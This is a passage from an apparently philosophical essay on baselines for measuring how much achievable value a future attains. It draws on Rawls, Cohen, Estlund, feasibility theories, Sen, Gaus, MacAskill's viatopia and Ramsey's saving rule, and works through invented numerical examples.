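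There are also more than two bodies of knowledge to choose from. In Kolodny and MacFarlane's variation, an adviser doesn't know where the miners are but understands the water better than the rescuers do. The adviser knows that blocking A would save exactly nine, while leaving both shafts open would save everyone if the miners are in A and nobody if they are in B. On the adviser's evidence, leaving both open saves five on average, so its expected shortfall is four lives against the best choice on that evidence and five against the best choice on all the facts. It has no shortfall against the best choice on the rescuers' evidence, which is also to leave both open. Like this adviser, Forethought's "well-informed" observer, who cannot predict chaotic processes, knows more than the people who must act, but not everything.

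### Three kinds of loss

A future can fall short because people did not know enough, because they were unwilling to do what they could, or because the better outcome was never available to them. An invented example shows how to separate these losses. Extinction is worth 0, and the best future that everyone could bring about together, knowing all the facts, is worth 100. An alliance of governments plans to found settlements in space, but a rival bloc refuses to take part whatever the alliance does. Without the bloc, the alliance can achieve at most 60.

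The alliance has to choose a constitution for the settlements. One of two ambitious designs would produce the full 60 and the other would produce nothing, and the evidence favours neither, so picking one has an expected value of 30. A cautious third design is certain to produce 40. The alliance sensibly adopts it, but then halves the budget to pay for tax cuts, which also halves the value of the future to 20.

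| Baseline | Value | Score of the future | Further loss at this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone together, with all the facts | 100 | 20% | – |
| The alliance, with all the facts | 60 | 33% | 40, never available to the alliance |
| The alliance, on its evidence | 40 | 50% | 20, from ignorance |
| What the alliance did | 20 | 100% | 20, from unwillingness |

The three losses add up to the full shortfall of 80, but the split between ignorance and unwillingness depends on which is corrected first. If the alliance had known which ambitious design would work but had still halved the budget, it would have achieved 30, only 10 more than it did. Full funding would then have added another 30. In this order, ignorance accounts for 10 units of the loss and unwillingness for 30, instead of 20 each. Ten of the units require both knowledge and money, so there is no more reason to attribute them to one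 cause than to the other. Averaging the two orders gives 15 for ignorance and 25 for unwillingness.

People can also choose to remain ignorant. Suppose the alliance could have given up 5 units of value to run a trial settlement that would have shown which design works. Its best plan, given its evidence, would then have been to run the trial and adopt the right design, for a value of 55. Only 5 units of the loss would come from ignorance, and 35 would come from unwillingness to run the trial and fund the result.

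An actualist would go further than any of these adjustments and not count value lost through unwillingness. If the alliance was always going to halve the budget, the best it would have achieved on its original evidence is 20, so the future scores 100%. A securitist would ask whether the alliance could have protected the budget by passing a law at the start.

If the agent is humanity instead of the alliance, the largest loss, 40 units, counts as unwillingness. The alliance could never have obtained those units, but humanity could have, because the rival bloc was able to cooperate and chose not to. If the causes are taken in the same order as in the table, unwillingness then accounts for 60 of the 80 units lost, and ignorance for the other 20.

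## Rawls's realistic utopia and the limits of the feasible

In *The Law of Peoples*, John Rawls (1999) describes a realistic utopia, the most just society that human nature and workable institutions allow. As a baseline, it is more modest than the best physically possible future but more ambitious than what people would choose today.

Rawls takes the idea of a realistic utopia from Rousseau, who wanted to consider "men as they are and laws as they might be". For Rawls, "men as they are" means people's moral and psychological nature and how it works under political institutions, not the motives people happen to have now. He assumes that people who grow up under just institutions will support them, so a society may be able to sustain arrangements that its present members would reject.

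To be realistic, the ideal must be stable given the laws of nature, and its principles must be usable in ongoing politics. For example, Rawls would compare citizens by their rights, opportunities, income and wealth, because everyone can see these, unlike a people's overall utility. He also excludes a world in which everyone shares one faith, because free institutions lead people to different beliefs, even though some people might think such a world happier.

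Rawls writes that "the limits of the possible are not given by the actual", because people can change their institutions and much else. He accepts that we therefore have to rely on conjecture and argue as well as we can that a better society could exist in the future.

Rawls's ideal is a standard of justice, not total value, so anyone using it to calculate the fraction of value a society achieves has to put a value on it. Suppose the most just workable society is worth 40, and a richer one with fewer liberties is worth 45. Rawls gives basic liberties priority over the general good, so the first society is his ideal, and the second has 112.5% of its value. Someone who cares only about total wellbeing would need a baseline of 45, even if they agreed with Rawls about what institutions can do.

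A world could also meet Rawls's standard completely, once every society was liberal or at least "decent", his term for a nonliberal society that respects human rights, consults its members and does not attack its neighbours. More wealth or more people would not bring such a world closer to the ideal.

### Full compliance and favourable conditions

Rawls calls the description of a just society "ideal theory". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls* explains, it rests on two assumptions. The first is that everyone is generally willing to comply with the principles of justice, so there is no crime or aggressive war. The second is that conditions are reasonably favourable, so hunger does not overwhelm people's capacity for moral reasoning, and states are not struggling with famine or collapse.

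Nonideal theory deals with a world in which these assumptions fail. In international affairs, Rawls discusses "outlaw states", which refuse to comply, and "burdened societies", whose history or poverty makes just institutions very hard to achieve. He thinks the ideal has to come first, because without it nonideal theory "lacks an objective, an aim". Nonideal theory is then the search for steps towards the ideal that are morally permissible, politically possible and likely to work. For example, well-ordered peoples may fight an outlaw state in self-defence and put pressure on it by refusing economic assistance. Their long-run aim is for it to join them in honouring the same law.

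Full compliance and realistic utopia can lead to different baselines. Suppose a constitution would be worth 60 if everyone complied with it, but only 5 if people raised under it complied as much as they actually would. If we assume full compliance, this constitution sets a baseline of at least 60. If we ask what human nature can sustain, we exclude it, and the best remaining constitution might be worth 40. *Constructivism, Strict Compliance, and Realistic Utopianism* criticizes Rawls for conflating the two ideas, and finds only realistic utopia well motivated.

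*The Law of Peoples* partly answers this criticism. Rawls requires a society's institutions to give its citizens a sense of justice as they grow up, and he allows for lapses as long as enough other people do their part. Compliance is then partly a prediction about how people would turn out, which can be wrong. On this reading, Rawls's baseline is 40.

### Cohen on facts and principles

The philosopher G. A. Cohen denied that facts about human nature can shape justice at the deepest level. Bertram (2003), in *Cohen on facts and principles*, describes the basic argument as really simple. It has three premises, and an invented example about doctors' pay shows how they work:

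1. Whenever a fact supports a principle, there is an explanation of why it does. Someone may believe that doctors should earn more than other people because they would otherwise work less. This fact is relevant only if it matters how much doctors work.
2. The explanation involves a more basic principle, which a person could still hold if the fact were false. Here it might be that a society should set pay so that its worst-off members do as well as possible. If doctors would work just as hard for equal pay, the same principle would favour equal pay.
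3. The series of explanations comes to an end. If the more basic principle also rests on a fact, the first two premises apply again, but nobody who clearly understands what her principles are and why she holds them can have an infinite series of reasons.

The last principle in the series therefore rests on no fact. *Cohen on Rescuing Justice from the Facts (ch.6)* (2009) quotes a passage showing that Cohen meant this to apply to anyone's principles, whether correct or not.

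Rawls's defenders can accept much of this. Ronzoni and Valentini (2008) argue in *On the meta-ethical status of constructivism* that Cohen's thesis does not refute constructivism, which holds that principles are justified if they result from a suitable procedure, such as Rawls's imagined agreement under fair conditions. They think Cohen and the constructivists are answering different questions about ethics.

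Pogge (2008), in *COHEN TO THE RESCUE!*, distinguishes facts that a principle refers to from facts that must hold for the principle to apply. The principle "Create the most just society that people are able to sustain" refers to people's abilities, but a person could accept it without knowing what those abilities are. An ultimate principle of this kind would satisfy Cohen and still lead to Rawls's baseline.

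Political realists, who want political philosophy to start from how politics actually works, object that nobody can judge a principle without considering what happens when people follow it. If following it makes them miserable, that is a reason to reject it. Cohen can answer that this reason depends on a further principle, that misery is bad. But realists can reply that principles this general settle very little. Two people who agree that misery is bad and freedom is good may still disagree about every existing government.

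Wiens (2014), in *Political Ideals and the Feasibility Frontier*, interprets Cohen's fact-free principles as evaluative, meaning that they rank possible worlds but do not direct anyone to bring a particular one about. If Wiens is right, Cohen's argument is about the measure of value rather than the baseline. The principles that give one society a value of 20 and another a value of 100 may hold whatever people are like, but whether people can achieve the society worth 100 still depends on the facts.

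### What people cannot do and what they will not do

In *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy*, Estlund (2011) makes a different case for demanding standards. He grants that nobody has a duty to do the impossible, but argues that people have many duties they will never fulfil. He defines being able to do something as tending to succeed if one tries and does not give up. By this definition, Professor Procrastinate is able to write the review she will never write, but nobody is able to draw the jack of hearts from a shuffled pack, although someone may draw it by chance.

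Between these cases are people who cannot bring themselves to act. Estlund imagines Bill, who dumps his rubbish by the road because he is too selfish to make himself wrap it and leave it at the kerb. Estlund sets aside phobias and addictions, and Bill has neither. He would succeed if he tried and kept trying, so his selfishness does not excuse him. Nina, then Kim and eventually everyone else ask for the same excuse. Estlund argues that if selfishness does not excuse Bill, it does not excuse any of them, so a standard of justice can be correct even if human nature prevents people from ever meeting it.

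Estlund applies this to an economic system devised by the political theorist Joseph Carens. People earn money in an ordinary market, the government redistributes it so that everyone has the same income, and everyone still works to earn as much as possible before tax. Suppose this is the constitution worth 60 with full compliance and 5 without it. He agrees that nobody should introduce such a system among people who will not comply, but it could still be true that they ought to introduce it *and* comply. If so, a society worth 20 would achieve 33% of what justice requires, compared with 50% of Rawls's baseline.

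Estlund accepts that Carens's system may be too demanding, since a duty to maximize earnings would require parents to stop reading bedtime stories unless the stories made them more productive. But he thinks the value of time with one's children could justify an exception, while parents' inability to give it up could not. If inability were enough, being cruel by nature would excuse cruelty. In *Precis of Utopophobia*, Estlund (2020) claims more generally that a theory of justice is not defective merely because there is little or no chance that any society will ever meet its standard.

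Wiens replies that some motivational limits are nothing to be ashamed of. When a lot is at stake and nobody can be sure that others will cooperate, decent people may be too afraid to go first. He thinks the breakdown of economic cooperation between the two world wars was such a case. These people are not like Bill, and it seems strange to say that cooperation was fully within their power. Wiens later challenged the claim that people can do what they cannot bring themselves to do, and Estlund defended it in *Reply to Wiens* (2015).

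Others object that a principle cannot be sound if people who are committed to justice could not live happy and worthwhile lives under it. Estlund can partly agree, since he accepts that a duty can be too demanding. He disagrees with them about motives that do not protect anything of value, such as Bill's.

Estlund's argument, like possibilism, is more convincing as a way to set baselines than as advice. But it does not support a baseline of 100, the best that physics allows, because some physically possible futures would require billions of people to coordinate by luck, and people cannot make themselves lucky by trying hard.

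### Three accounts of feasibility

A baseline defined by what is "feasible" needs a test of feasibility. Brennan and Southwood (2007), in *Feasibility in Action and Attitude*, propose that an action is feasible if the person would have a reasonable probability of success if they tried. They contrast a lazy father, who will almost certainly stay in bed instead of watching his daughter's hockey match, with an untrained person who attempts brain surgery. If the father has a 1% chance of trying and a 95% chance of succeeding if he tries, his overall chance is only 0.95%, but going to the match is still feasible. The surgery is not feasible if only one attempt in a thousand would succeed, even if the untrained person is certain to try.

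This differs from Forethought's percentile, which depends on each future's overall chance of happening. If humanity has a 1 in 100,000 chance of trying to create a wonderful future, and a 90% chance of success if it tries, Brennan and Southwood's test counts that future as feasible. But its overall chance is less than 1 in 10,000, so if no other future is as good, the future at the 99.99th percentile is worth less. Forethought's baseline therefore leaves out some of the value that people could have had by trying.

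Feasibility also depends on who is trying. Brennan and Southwood count governments and companies as agents, but not people in general. If a parliament tries to introduce Carens's system, the citizens' selfishness is part of the circumstances it faces, and it will probably fail. If all the citizens could try together, trying would include working hard and paying the tax, and they would probably succeed.

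It also seems wrong to call a task feasible for someone who would be sure to succeed if they tried but is unable to try. One defence of the account is that this impression is mistaken. Southwood and Gilabert (2016) argue that this defence either exposes the account to other counterexamples or fails to solve the problem.

Gilabert and Lawford-Smith's *Political Feasibility* starts from the rough idea that a state of affairs is feasible if we could bring it about. It uses two tests. Hard constraints, such as logic and the laws of nature, rule an outcome out. Soft constraints, such as poverty, weak institutions or hostile traditions, only make it less likely, so outcomes that pass the first test can be more or less feasible. The table applies both tests to four invented outcomes, none of which breaks a hard constraint.

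| Best outcome under | Value | Chance if a government tries | Score of a society worth 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical limits only | 100 | 0.0001% | 20% |
| Carens's system with full compliance | 60 | 0.1% | 33% |
| Workable institutions | 40 | 20% | 50% |
| Present motives | 25 | 90% | 80% |

The first test sets the baseline at 100, while the second sets one only once someone chooses a cut-off. If an outcome needs at least a 10% chance to count, the baseline is 40, but with a 50% cut-off it is 25. Cowen (2004) also considers feasibility a matter of degree, and asks what it then means to call a policy the "best feasible option". A sensible answer would state the cut-off along with the score.

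Wiens thinks the division into hard and soft constraints does not fit how people use the word "feasible". In 2012 the Nigerian president, Goodluck Jonathan, said it was not feasible to start free trade across Africa in 2017. He meant that conditions would not be suitable, not that free trade would break a law of nature. Wiens also argues that there are firm limits to the money, skill and political will a society can obtain, even if nobody knows exactly what those limits are.

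His alternative comes from economics, where a production possibility frontier marks the most an economy can produce with its resources. Wiens extends the idea to technology, institutions and motivation. An outcome is feasible only if society has, or could build up, resources that would bring it about. He offers this as a necessary condition, so an outcome that meets it might still be infeasible.

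A society must be able to have enough of all the required resources at the same time. In one of Wiens's examples, a reform needs 12 units of institutional capacity and 20 of motivation, as well as technology and money. Suppose a society has 16 units each of institutional capacity and motivation, and can gain one unit of motivation by spending two units of capacity, perhaps on civic education. Raising motivation to 20 would use 8 units of capacity, leaving only 8 of the 12 that the reform needs. If the society first builds its capacity up to 20, it can spend 8 and still have 12, so the reform is infeasible now but feasible later.

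The baselines of 25 and 40 can therefore both be right. The best a society can reach soon, with the motives its citizens have, is 25, but generations of investment in institutions that change those motives can raise that to 40.

Wiens doubts that anyone can estimate the frontier with confidence beyond the medium term, because many variables interact and early choices can close off later ones. He concludes that political philosophers should stop using ideals as long-term targets. Steps that make a society more like an unreachable ideal can also make it worse. For instance, adopting Carens's tax without the work ethic takes a society from 20 to 5.

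A baseline doesn't have to be a target, so it avoids the second problem but still faces the first. If we know only that the best workable institutions are worth between 30 and 50, a society worth 20 achieves between 40% and 67% of the value they allow.

*Making sense of feasibility constraints. An agent-centered account* criticizes both Wiens's account and Gilabert and Lawford-Smith's for describing constraints from the outside, which gives little guidance to the people who have to act. This matters less for a score, since someone who compares a society with a baseline usually views that society from the outside.

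### One society, three scores

If extinction is worth 0, a society worth 20 scores 20% against the limit of physics (100), 50% against the best workable institutions (40), and 80% against the best that present motives allow (25).

| Score | Shortfall | Question |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of 100 | 80 | How much of what matter and energy allow has the society achieved? |
| 50% of 40 | 20 | How close is it to the best society that people could sustain if they grew up under better institutions? |
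| 80% of 25 | 5 | How well is it doing, given what its present members are willing to do? |

Voters deciding whether to re-elect a government may well want the third score. The government had only a few years and could not remake its citizens, so it makes sense to compare its results with the 25 units that were within reach. People drafting a constitution need the second score, since the constitution will affect what later generations are willing to do. The first score suits someone asking how much is at stake in the very long run, but it is almost no use for judging how well anyone has governed.

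The third score can also hide injustice. Estlund mentions men who cannot stand to be at a business meeting with a woman. If most men in the society are like this, the baseline of 25 leaves out everything women would have achieved in the jobs closed to them. Suppose schools change these attitudes over a generation, raising the best that present motives allow from 25 to 32. If the society is still worth 20, its third score falls from 80% to 62.5%, although nothing has become worse. The second score stays at 50%, because Rawls's baseline already includes the people citizens could become.

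A reform that raises the society's value from 20 to 24 adds 4 percentage points to its score against the limits of physics, 10 to its score against Rawls's ideal, and 16 to its score against what people are willing to do when the reforms begin. A government that wants credit for the reform will therefore prefer the lowest baseline. If later reforms achieved Rawls's ideal in full, the society would score 100% on his baseline, 40% on the physical one, and 160% on the one based on people's initial willingness.

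## Sen's case against measuring from an ideal

A government choosing between two reforms may not need a baseline. If one reform would raise a society's value from 20 to 24 and the other would raise it to 22, the first is better by 2 units, whether the best possible society is worth 25, 40 or 100. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen raised this point as a general objection to theories of perfect justice in a 2006 article, *What Do We Want from a Theory of Justice?*, and developed it in *The Idea of Justice* (2009). He argues in the book that identifying a fully just society is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for choosing between policies or institutions.

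Sen writes that knowing the *Mona Lisa* is the ideal picture does not help someone choose between a Picasso and a Dalí. In a lecture with the same title as the book, Sen (2008) adds that although we can be certain Everest is the tallest mountain in the world, we do not need to know this to compare Kilimanjaro with Mount McKinley. Kilimanjaro is 5,895 metres high and McKinley is 6,190, or 67% and 70% of Everest's height. Calculating these percentages requires both mountains' heights, which already show that McKinley is taller.

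The same is true of the fraction of achievable value. Calculating it for two futures requires knowing the value of each, and those values already show which is better and by how much.

### Comparing without a best

A reviewer in La Vie des idées objects that height is a simple and well-known measure, whereas people who argue about justice disagree about whether to measure liberty, collective happiness or something else. The objection shows that comparisons need a measure, but a measure does not need a maximum, since people could measure mountains in metres before anyone knew which was the tallest.

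Some measures do have a maximum. Estlund (2016), in *Just and Juster*, gives the example of purity. One sample of water is purer than another only because it is closer to being completely pure, so nobody can understand the comparison without the idea of perfect purity. If justice is like purity, Sen's first claim fails. Whether value is like purity depends on the axiology. On the total view, value is like height, since no total is perfect. On strict negative utilitarianism, it is more like purity, because one future is better than another only if it is closer to having no suffering.

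Estlund grants that comparisons are enough for making choices, as long as they include the sizes of differences. Suppose a campaigner can work for a reform that would certainly add 4 units of value or one that would add 8 but might fail. The second is the better choice if its chance of success is above 50%. This calculation requires more than a ranking, but it does not require a perfect society for comparison. Unlike Forethought, Estlund does not derive the sizes from gambles, because he does not think one gamble can be more just than another.

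He also argues that a theory of justice needs some basis for its comparisons. People are surer that slavery is unjust than they are of most rankings, and a theorist who refuses to call anything unjust gives up that evidence. But Estlund points out that for Rawls a society can be "just through and through" and still fall short of the best just arrangement. If full justice scored 100%, some arrangements could therefore score higher.

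Comparisons do not always identify a best option. Sen imagines three children who quarrel over a flute. Anne is the only one who can play it, Bob is so poor that he has no toys, and Carla made it. Each child's claim rests on an impartial principle, and Sen doubts that any of the three must always prevail. Everyone might still agree that giving the flute to any of the children is better than throwing it away. Such a ranking can rule out bad choices without providing a baseline. A ranking is certain to have a top option only if it is complete and consistent and covers a finite number of options.

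### Close in features, far apart in value

Sen also claims that knowing the ideal is not enough to rank the alternatives, because one option can be closer to the ideal than another in composition but further from it in value. He describes a person who prefers red wine to white, but would rather drink either than a mixture of the two. Suppose red is worth 10 to this person, white 7 and an equal mixture 3. The mixture is closer to red wine in composition than white wine is, since it is half red, but it has only 30% of red wine's value, compared with 70% for white.

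A situation can also differ from an ideal in several ways at once, and the ideal doesn't show how to weigh those differences. Suppose three people share 30 units of income, and everyone agrees that 10 each would be ideal. One actual distribution is 4, 13 and 13, and another is 6, 6 and 18. The first is more equal by the gap between richest and poorest, which is 9 instead of 12, but the second is more equal by the poorest person's income, which is 6 instead of 4. A society can breach Rawls's principles in far more ways, by restricting different liberties as well as by distributing goods unfairly.

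A reform that makes one feature of an economy ideal can reduce the economy's total value. Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster stated the general result in 1956, in *The General Theory of Second Best*. If something prevents an economy from meeting one of the conditions for an optimum, meeting all the others is in general no longer the best policy.

As a simple case, suppose a polluting monopoly makes a chemical. Buyers value the first tonne at about 20, and each further tonne at 1 less than the one before. Each tonne costs 4 to produce, and its pollution does 10 units of harm to the neighbours. The ideal has two features: competition, which drives the price down to the producer's costs, and a pollution tax of 10 per tonne to match the harm. The total value of producing *q* tonnes is their value to buyers minus production costs and the harm from pollution, which comes to 6*q* − *q*²/2, so closing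 the factory gives a value of zero.

| Arrangement | Output (tonnes) | Total value | Share of the ideal's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monopoly, no tax | 8 | 16 | 89% |
| Monopoly, tax of 10 | 3 | 13.5 | 75% |
| Competition, no tax | 16 | −32 | −178% |
| Competition, tax of 10 | 6 | 18 | 100% |

The monopolist restricts output to keep the price high, which also limits the pollution. Competition alone doubles output and makes the industry's total value negative. The tax alone cuts output too far. Each reform brings the industry one feature closer to the ideal but reduces total value unless the other comes with it. If the monopoly has to stay, the best tax is 4 rather than 10. It brings output to 6 tonnes and total value to 18, which is 100% of the ideal's value, even though the industry has neither of the ideal's features.

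Sen's wine example is an objection to estimating the fraction of achievable value by counting how many features of an ideal future a real one shares. It is not an objection to the fraction itself, which measures closeness in value. A future with all the wealth, freedom and knowledge of the best one, but with a single serious moral error, might score 90% on such a count and still be worth less than a much plainer future.

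### A sure gain or a distant peak

Sometimes a later gain in value requires a temporary loss. The philosopher A. John Simmons raised this objection to Sen in *Ideal and Nonideal Theory* (2010), comparing more just societies to higher ground. A climber trying to reach the summit should not simply choose the higher of two foothills, because the lower one may be on the better route. Simmons concludes that people need to know where the summit is before they can choose a route to it.

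The philosopher Gerald Gaus accepted that such dilemmas arise, but doubted that anyone knows enough about the ideal. In a passage from his book, quoted in the *Introduction to Symposium on Gerald Gaus' The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2017), he describes a dilemma he calls The Choice, between "relatively certain (perhaps large) local improvements in justice" and the pursuit of an ideal.

In a reply to critics, Gaus (2018) imagines a society that runs each of four areas (public goods, private goods, incomes and employment) through markets, bureaucracy or democratic votes, which gives 81 possible combinations. At present, bureaucracy runs public goods and markets run the other three areas. One kind of socialist scores this arrangement at 50 and their ideal at 100. The ideal keeps the market for private goods and puts the other three areas to a vote.

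If the society starts by voting on public goods, it moves closer to the ideal but may fall to 40, because the rich can use their money to control the vote. If it lets officials set incomes instead, it may rise to 60. Gaus counts the second change as a step away from the ideal, since it puts an expert elite in charge of much of the economy. Counting shared institutions would not show this, because the society shares one area with the ideal both before and after the change, so even closeness in features depends on a judgement about which features matter.

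Gaus borrows a model from the biologist Stuart Kauffman, in which an organism's fitness depends on *N* genes, each affected by *K* others. If *K* is zero, each gene contributes separately, and improving them one at a time leads to the best organism. As *K* rises, changing one gene alters what others contribute, and the fitness landscape fills with lower peaks, where changing any one gene reduces fitness. Gaus argues that institutions interact in the same way, so The Choice is almost certain to arise when there are enough of them. Defenders of Rawls answer that people who work on local injustices can develop an idea of full justice as they go, and need not choose between local improvement and the ideal.

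How much a society should sacrifice to pursue the ideal depends on its chance of reaching it. Suppose that after its first step, Gaus's society gets one chance to reach the ideal, and otherwise stays where it is. If it has moved to 60, the chance is 5%, and the expected value is 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 60 = 62. If it has moved to 40, it needs at least a 37% chance to do as well. If the ideal is worth only 80, it needs a chance of about 53%. Gaus thinks people would drastically revise their estimate of the ideal as they approached it, because they have never seen such a society work, so the figure of 100 is the least reliable in the example.

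Simmons is right that a society should look beyond its next step. But the calculation uses the value of the place each route may lead to, whether or not that place is the best of all. A third society worth 150 that neither route could reach would not change the answer. Sen can therefore accept the point about foothills, as long as people compare whole futures and not just the next reform.

In *Are transcendental theories of justice redundant?* (2010), Robeyns rejects Sen's claim that theories of perfect justice are redundant, but agrees that theorists should give them less attention. In *Amartya Sen's Redundancy and Priority Claims in The Idea of Justice* (2010), she describes a society that could become more just in the long run only by sacrificing one generation for those that follow. She thinks any theory that guides such decisions relies on principles of perfect justice. These decisions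 do require principles for weighing generations against each other, but those principles are part of the measure of value and do not identify the maximum.

### Viatopia

In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill also wants to avoid using a vision of a perfect society as a guide, because past utopias often look terrible to later generations and he expects that ours would too. He also rejects "protopianism", the policy of solving the most urgent problems one at a time, which Karl Popper called piecemeal engineering. He fears that many huge problems will arrive together around the time of superintelligence (AI far beyond the best human abilities), and that protopianism offers no way to rank them. It might also lead people to take quick gains that make the long run worse.

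MacAskill instead proposes viatopia, "an intermediate state of society that is on track for a near-best ...". He likens this to a teenager who gets a good education before knowing what to do in life, and to lost travellers who climb to higher ground to look around. A viatopia might have material abundance, very little risk of catastrophe, and ways of making decisions that let better arguments win over time. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* (2026), he compares the approach to the US Constitutional Convention, which settled a process and left room for experiment.

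People can pursue these things without describing the best future, but the definition still depends on that future's value. The 90% threshold for a near-best future rises and falls with the baseline, so the baseline partly determines whether a society is a viatopia. Suppose "on track" means having a better than even chance of a near-best future. One society has a 60% chance of a future worth 95 and a 40% chance of one worth 10. Another is certain of a future worth 88.

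| Value of the best feasible future | First society | Second society |
|---|---|---|
| 95 | viatopia | viatopia |
| 100 | viatopia | not a viatopia |
| 200 | not a viatopia | not a viatopia |

The second society has the higher expected value in every row, 88 compared with 61, but with a baseline of 100, someone who aimed for viatopia would choose the first. MacAskill's case against solving problems one at a time shows that people should consider distant consequences. A comparison of expected values already includes those consequences, so his case does not justify choosing the first society.

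### The ship and the island

A participant in the forum's 2026 *Better Futures Discussion Thread* questioned the opening image of *No Easy Eutopia*, in which humanity sails for a distant island. The participant preferred to picture society as a ship already moving through better and worse waters, where the priority is to improve the ship so that it reliably reaches better ones. The participant agreed that near-best futures are rare and favoured ambitious reforms of institutions and even of human psychology, but asked why anyone should aim for an island that humanity will probably miss, according to the series. Gaus's Choice came up as a parallel, since the way to better waters nearby may lead away from the island.

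Moorhouse conceded that the image of a ship sailing to an island could mislead. Life on board can go well or badly before the ship arrives, or after it misses the island, and the value of the voyage may depend on the route. He also agreed that maximizing the chance of a great future could be a bad strategy, because it might mean concentrating power in a few people and hoping they use it well. He defended the pursuit of great futures as a rule of thumb for finding acts with high expected value, and hoped it would usually lead to the same choices as pursuing gradual improvement. For example, concentrating power looks bad for both aims.

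Suppose the island, a great future, is worth 100 and the likely alternative is worth 5. Suppose also that improving the ship would add 2 units to the alternative, which is almost certain to come about. An act that raised the chance of the great future by one percentage point would add only 0.95 units, so improving the ship would be better. An act that raised the chance by three points would add 2.85 units, which is more than improving the ship would add. The critic is right that the small chance of reaching the island counts against aiming for it, but the island's value matters too. Viatopia is itself a proposal for improving the ship, although MacAskill judges the ship by its chance of reaching the island.

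### When the maximum matters

Choices like this one require knowing the value and probability of each outcome, including outcomes far better than today's, but not which outcome is best. Judging how well people have used their chances does require knowing the best outcome. Hinsch (2011) notes that even an unreachable ideal may serve as a benchmark of how good or bad a society is.

An upper limit can also help people decide whether to keep looking for something better. Suppose the best known constitution is worth 36 units of value, and holding a convention to look for a better one would use up 3. If no workable constitution is worth more than 40, the convention can gain at most 4 units, so it is worth holding only if the chance of success is above 75%. If there might be a constitution worth 100, a 5% chance of finding it is enough to justify the convention.

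## Ramsey's Bliss as a ceiling for an endless future

A community that enjoys 5 units of value every year forever has an infinite total, and so does one that enjoys 10, although the second is better off every year. The economist and philosopher Frank Ramsey faced this problem when he worked out how much of its income a nation should save. Saving means consuming less now, but it builds up capital, such as machines and buildings, that benefits later generations.

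Economists often keep the total enjoyment in an endless future finite by discounting, which means giving enjoyment less weight the later it comes. Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, called this "ethically indefensible". But without discounting, many savings plans produce infinite enjoyment, so we cannot choose between them by comparing their totals.

Ramsey's solution was to measure how far enjoyment falls short of a ceiling. A community can maintain a higher rate of enjoyment as it accumulates capital, but he assumed that this rate could not rise without limit. More capital might eventually stop adding to income or leisure, or people might already have everything they could enjoy. The rate might also approach a limit without ever reaching it. Ramsey called the maximum obtainable rate Bliss, and noted that it may be lower than the maximum conceivable rate. A nation should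 save so as to minimize its total shortfall from Bliss over all time.

Bliss is a rate of enjoyment, not a complete future. A poor community cannot reach Bliss in its first year, so even its best plan falls short for a while. If that best plan is the baseline, the value lost under any other plan is that plan's total shortfall from Bliss over time minus the best plan's total shortfall.

### A shortfall without a fraction

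Suppose Bliss is 10 units a year. One path yields 4 a year for five years and another yields 7, and both yield 10 a year forever after. Both totals are infinite, but the shortfalls from Bliss sum to 5 × 6 = 30 and 5 × 3 = 15, so the second path is better by 15 units.

The fraction of achievable value fails here because its denominator, the difference between the baseline and the zero point, is infinite. We can instead count value over a fixed number of years, with extinction worth 0 a year, and see how the fraction changes as that number grows.

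| Years counted | Path starting at 4, as a share of Bliss | Path starting at 7, as a share of Bliss | Difference in total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70% | 85% | 15 |
| 100 | 97% | 98.5% | 15 |
| 10,000 | 99.97% | 99.985% | 15 |

Both shares approach 100%, as they would for a path with a million years of misery before Bliss. The difference stays at 15, and like any shortfall, it does not depend on the zero point.

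### The saving rule

Ramsey's rule for how much to save is that the rate of saving, multiplied by the marginal utility of consumption (the extra enjoyment from spending one more pound), should equal the current shortfall from Bliss. He illustrated this with a made-up table in which a family gets 2 units of enjoyment a year if it spends £150, 3 at £200, 4 at £300 and 5 at £500. It reaches Bliss, which is 8 units, at £5,000.

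By his rule, a family with an income of £500 should save about £300 and spend £200. John Maynard Keynes showed him a simple way to derive this, by asking what would happen if the family spent £1 more this year:

1. The extra pound adds 1/60 of a unit of enjoyment. Ramsey estimated this marginal utility by fitting a curve to the entries around £200.
2. The family now saves £299 instead of £300. It needs about 1/300 of a year longer to save the full £300, so it reaches every later stage on the way to Bliss 1/300 of a year late.
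3. The delay gives the family 1/300 of a year more at its present 3 units and 1/300 of a year less at Bliss. This costs (8 − 3) ÷ 300, or 1/60 of a unit.

The gain equals the loss, so the family cannot do better by saving slightly more or slightly less. In symbols, if *s* is saving, *u* is marginal utility, *B* is Bliss and *U* is present enjoyment, the gain from the extra pound is *u* and the loss is (*B* − *U*) ÷ *s*. Setting them equal gives

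*s* × *u* = *B* − *U*

For the family, this is 300 × 1/60 = 8 − 3. The same curve shows what goes wrong with other plans.

| Spending | Saving | Saving × marginal utility | Shortfall from Bliss | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £150 | £350 | 8.2 | 6 | saves too much |
| £200 | £300 | 5 | 5 | best |
| £300 | £200 | 0.7 | 4 | saves too little |

Ramsey admitted that saving 60% of income was far more than anyone would normally suggest. He also found it remarkable that the rule does not include the interest rate. Keynes's argument explains why, since it uses only the length of the delay and the loss it causes.

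How much the family should save depends on the level of Bliss. If Bliss were 7 units instead of 8, the family should save about £274, and if it were 9, about £324. By contrast, doubling the baseline did not change the value of any act in the comparison between preventing catastrophe and improving the future. Bliss is both the baseline and the level the family is trying to reach, so each delay loses more value when Bliss is higher. Ramsey therefore thought that the prospect of inventions that would raise Bliss was a reason to save more, although inventions that made income easier to earn were a reason to save less.

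The rule also makes the strong assumptions that the community lasts forever with the same population size and tastes, that no later generation selfishly consumes the savings, and that no disaster destroys them. Ramsey considered wars and earthquakes the most serious omission.

### Where the device fails

A path can approach Bliss and still have an infinite total shortfall. Suppose the shortfall is 10 units in the first year, 10/2 in the second, 10/3 in the third and so on. It shrinks towards zero, but so slowly that the sum grows without limit. A path with half this shortfall is better in every year, but its total is also infinite, so Ramsey's instruction cannot rank the two. If the shortfalls were instead 10, 10/4, 10/9 and so on, they would sum to about 16.4. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019) recounts that the economist Sukhamoy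 Chakravarty pointed out in 1962 that sums of shortfalls need not be finite.

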